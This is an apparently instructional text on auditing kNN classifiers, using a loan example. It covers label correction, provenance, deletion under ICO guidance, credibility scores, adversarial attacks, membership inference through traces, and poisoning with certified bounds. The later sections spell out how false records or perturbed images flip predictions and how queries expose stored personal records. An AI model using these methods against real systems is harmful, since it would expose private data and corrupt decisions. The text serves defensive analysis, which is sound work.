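Finding a set of training records whose removal would reverse a decision doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because such a set can always be found. The size of the set is more useful. If removing one record would reverse a refusal, a reviewer should check that record carefully. If 211 would have to be removed, disputing them one by one is hopeless unless they share a fault, such as having been labelled by the same careless annotator.

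Correcting labels is a much stronger form of challenge than removing records. A removed voter's replacement often has the same label, but a corrected label moves the vote to the other side. With two labels and k = 5, correcting three labels on the winning side is always enough to reverse the decision, even where removal would take hundreds of records. An applicant who can show that the lender recorded three such labels wrongly doesn't need to search for records to remove.

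### Correcting the data

An engineer investigating a wrong prediction can start with the voters that supported it, which number at most five when k = 5. Some may have the wrong label, which the engineer can correct. Others may have the right label but lie too close to the new case, which points to a problem with the features or the encoder.

Neighbours can also suggest why a network made a mistake. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an image network had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had cited the mistake as evidence of racial bias. The ten nearest training images with that label showed seven black and three white basketball players, and the ball in them looked much like the football. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the football out of the photograph, the prediction changed to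 "racket", and all the neighbours showed white tennis players on grass. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the first mistake, but did not rule out bias.

Cropping the photograph gave better evidence than the neighbours did, because it tested a guess based on them. The program searched only for images with the predicted label, so it would have shown basketball players whatever had caused the mistake.

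A stored record may also be wrong because a program damaged it before training. Suppose an applicant's file correctly gives a monthly income, but a conversion step treats it as a yearly one. Correcting that one record would leave the error in every other record from the same source. To find the faulty step, an engineer needs the record's provenance, the history of where the data came from and what programs did to it.

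*PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that connects a bad prediction to this history. The system lists the training records with the most influence on the prediction, then traces each one back through a graph of the preparation steps, which covers whole datasets, rows and single values. The user can inspect the code of each step, ask questions in ordinary language, and check whether a correction works. The system estimates each record's influence using influence functions and a related method called TracIn, so its starting list is approximate. A kNN trace would give the same kind of tool an exact list to start from.

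*In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) stores provenance for each record, with enough extra information to work out the history of individual values. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (2022) attaches a variable to each original record, which is 1 if the record is present and 0 if it is absent. A program can then work out what the processed training set would contain without that record. Removing a single row from the store would not do this, because one original record can affect many processed ones, for example through an average or a rescaling, and those other effects would remain.

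### Deleting a record

Deleting a record from a plain kNN store immediately removes its vote from future predictions, but the encoder keeps whatever it learned from the record. The operator also has to delete the embedding, the original text or image, and any copies in the search index. If the operator logs old traces, those that refer to the deleted record become incomplete explanations.

Deletion can also change other people's results, as deleting B would for the applicant at (3, 3).

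The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), names kNN in *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI* as a type of model that contains training data by design. If that data is personal, storing or using the model counts as processing personal data, and passing the model to a customer counts as transferring the data. The ICO's *Debunking data protection myths about AI* lists as a myth the argument, made by some developers, that AI models do not store personal data.

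An operator can give someone access to their own record without altering the model. For correction or erasure, the ICO warns in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* that the operator may have to retrain or delete the model. Its example is the support vector machine, which keeps a few training examples and builds its decision rule around them. A plain kNN store needs no retraining. The ICO also expects few such requests, because these models keep only a small share of their training examples. That reasoning does not apply to a kNN store that keeps them all.

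Whether the encoder must be erased is harder to decide. According to the ICO, an operator who erases someone's training data has to erase a model built on those data only if the model contains them or someone could use it to infer them. The answer therefore depends on what an attacker could learn from the encoder. A failed attack, like the one on the MUNKEY image classifier, does not show that every other attack would fail.

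These rights can still apply to a record that contains no names. The ICO gives the example of a customer whose purchase pattern is unique. If the customer supplies a list of recent purchases, the company may be able to find the matching record, and if it can, it has to respond to the request. A kNN program can easily find the match by searching for a stored record at distance zero.

### Warning of unfamiliar inputs

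A kNN classifier always finds neighbours, so it needs a separate signal that a new case is unlike anything in the store. Papernot and McDaniel proposed a score called credibility, which uses neighbours at every layer of a trained network. For each layer, the program finds the 75 training examples whose outputs are most similar to those of the new input. It then calculates two numbers for each possible label j:

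α(j) = the number of these neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

p(j) = the share of calibration examples whose own α is at least as large as α(j)

The calibration examples are labelled cases that the builder keeps out of training. The program calculates α for each one, using its true label. The classifier predicts the label with the largest p, and that p is the prediction's credibility.

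Suppose a network has four layers and a new image has 75 neighbours in each, or 300 in total, of which 30 have labels other than 4. If 150 of 750 calibration images had at least 30 mismatched neighbours, a prediction of "4" has a credibility of 20%. The other 600 calibration images had fewer mismatched neighbours, and so stronger support.

The method was about as accurate as the original networks, at 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits. Papernot and McDaniel then gave the networks images unlike their training data and compared average credibility with the average probability from softmax:

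| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | Objects and animals | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

Credibility is lower in every row, but the two scores have different scales. Softmax is usually close to 100% for familiar images, whereas credibility is spread almost evenly between 0 and 100% for familiar data, as Card and colleagues note. Rejecting every image with credibility below 10% would therefore discard roughly one familiar image in ten. A fairer comparison would choose a threshold for each score that rejects the same share of familiar images, then count the unfamiliar ones that pass each threshold.

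High credibility can also help find wrong labels. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images that their classifier had confidently placed in a class other than the recorded one. They found, among others, a handwritten 4 labelled 9 and a house-number 5 labelled 1. A builder could check the stored records in the same way, leaving each one out of the vote on its own label.

Card and colleagues use distance more directly. Their classifier's probabilities are shares of the total weight, but its credibility score uses the weights before they are divided by that total. In the loan example, with the Gaussian kernel and h = 2, the applicant at (30, 30) is at distance 49 from the refusal E and at least 50 from every other record. Dividing by the total gives E more than 99.99% of the weight, so the lender refuses the loan with near certainty. But the undivided weights of all five records add up to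 only about 10⁻¹³⁰, which shows that the store contains nothing relevant.

The program compares this weight with those of calibration examples, as in the other method. Card and colleagues tested the score on the Covertype forest data by leaving one of the seven forest types out of training. Average credibility for that type was 0.2, compared with 0.9 for a softmax network that based credibility on its probabilities. The softmax network classified the omitted type as a clear example of one of the six types in its training data.

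Both scores come from conformal prediction, a statistical framework that can guarantee a chosen error rate by letting the classifier return several labels or none. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration examples, so it does not cover unfamiliar inputs. The warning works for those inputs only if the encoder places them far from the stored records.

In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) attacked a classifier by altering images of digits so that their embeddings moved towards those of stored images of another digit. The vote among neighbours has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. They assumed that the attacker knew the network and the whole training set. When they could change each pixel by up to a fifth of its range, accuracy fell from 98.83% to 17.44%.

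Rejecting every image with a credibility score below 0.1 was only a partial defence. It reduced accuracy on normal images to 91.15%, and 28% or 43% of the altered images still passed, depending on the attack. Each altered image that passed came with a list of real training images that supported the wrong answer.

A follow-up, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), is more favourable to the score. Digits had to be altered by an average of 3.39, measured as a straight-line distance between images, to reach a credibility of at least 0.275, and by 4.03 to reach the maximum score. The changes were clearly visible and included features of the wrong digit. The earlier measurements are similar, with an average change of 3.38 for an average credibility of 0.38. On simple digits, an attacker therefore has to make visible changes to reach these scores, although the follow-up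 warns that a better attack might avoid this.

### Exposing the people in the store

Someone who receives a trace containing other applicants' loan records learns private facts about them. Even the fact that a person is in the store can be sensitive, for instance if all the records describe patients with HIV. An attempt to find out whether a person is in the store is called a membership inference attack.

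*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) tests how easily explanations by example allow such an attack. The researchers trained logistic regressions on about 2,000 records at a time, requested an explanation for each training record, and checked whether the record appeared among its own most influential examples:

| Group | Share of the dataset | Revealed with 1 example | With 5 | With 10 |
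|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, all | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Hospital patients aged up to 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Census records, all | 100% | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Census, Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 21% | 40% | 48% |
| Census, Black | 10% | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| Census, aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

People unlike the rest of the data were often easier to expose, because few other records could replace theirs in the explanation. One small group, people under 20 in the census data, was an exception. Almost none of them earned more than $50,000, so age alone predicted the label and each person's record had little influence. The figures for young patients are rough, because each experiment included only four of them (0.2% of 2,000).

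For comparison, the researchers tried to infer membership from explanations that score features. That attack did no better than guessing on these two datasets, although it targeted neural networks rather than logistic regressions. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, says that showing influential training examples directly breaches the privacy of those records.

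The experiment did not include kNN, but a plain kNN trace must be worse. A stored record is at distance zero from itself, so anyone who enters a person's exact details will see that person's record at the top of the list, unless other records are identical. Someone who knows only some of the details can guess the rest and read the true values from the trace. Repeated queries can reveal the entire store. With k = 3, a query at (3, 3) returns A, B and C, and one at (7, 7) returns C, D and E, so two queries reveal all five of the lender's records.

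### Showing less

Card and colleagues suggest showing only weights and labels when the records are private. The applicant at (3, 3) would learn that the lender's inverse-distance vote gave 54.5% of the weight to one approval and the rest to two refusals. The applicant could use these to recompute the result and, if also given the weights before division, could see whether the case is unusual. But the applicant couldn't judge whether the three precedents are similar, or notice that B's label is a mistake. The weights can still expose someone. In Card and colleagues' classifier, a weight of exactly 1 before division means that the store contains a record with the same embedding. Rounding the weights would hide this, but the trace would no longer be exact.

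A lender could also show substitute examples, such as an invented applicant with similar features. These can illustrate the kind of case that led to the decision, but they were not used to make it, so the explanation is post hoc and cannot reveal an error in a real record. If the classifier itself uses invented records, the trace is exact but does not lead to any real loan. Using only records whose owners have agreed to disclosure would preserve real precedents, but the store would be smaller and perhaps biased.

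Another option is to show the full trace only to a reviewer. The ICO's guidance on individual rights gives some support for this. When a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects, the person concerned has a right to human intervention, to express their view, to contest the decision and to get an explanation of its logic. The reviewer must assess all the relevant data and have the authority to change the decision. A right to an explanation of the logic is not a right to see other people's records, so the applicant might get the weights and labels but would have to trust the reviewer to check the cases behind them.

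According to GDPRLocal's *ICO Artificial Intelligence*, a page by a compliance company, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since made UK law on automated decisions more permissive while adding safeguards, and the ICO has been preparing a statutory code. The guidance is therefore a good account of how the regulator classifies a kNN store, but not a reliable statement of current rights over automated decisions, and it applies only to the UK.

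### False records

An attacker who can add records to a store can change a prediction without altering the new case. With k = 3, one false approval at (3, 3) pushes C out of the lender's trace and turns a two-to-one vote against the loan into a two-to-one vote for it. With k = 5, three false records close to a new case are always enough to decide the vote, whether the store holds five records or 549,361. Half the ToxiGen predictions would stay the same if more than 200 genuine records were removed, but would change if three false ones were added.

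For a plain vote, a builder can calculate how many false records a prediction is certain to withstand, which is known as a certified bound. Suppose k is odd and v of the k voters have the predicted label. Each added or altered record can cost that label at most one vote, so r such records cannot change the prediction if

r ≤ v − (k + 1)/2

With k = 5, a unanimous vote withstands two false records, a four-to-one vote withstands one, and a three-to-two vote may not withstand even one. With k = 75, a unanimous vote withstands 37, but its trace is 15 times as long and includes records less similar to the case being classified.

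A Gaussian kernel average offers more protection against false records where stored records are dense. Each added record contributes a weight of at most 1 before division, so r of them cannot overturn a lead of more than r. A case with 400 very similar precedents on one side and few on the other could withstand hundreds of false records. For the applicant at (3, 3), the lead is only about 0.04, so a single false refusal would be enough to overturn it. The drawback is again the trace, which now includes every stored record.

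Both bounds assume that false records leave the distances unchanged, so the builder has to fix the scale of the features in advance. If the encoder trains on the false records, the bounds no longer apply.

False records that change a vote appear in its trace, where a reviewer can ask who added them and when. Three nearly identical records added by one source on the same day, for example, would look suspicious. But false records used only to train the encoder might not appear in any trace.
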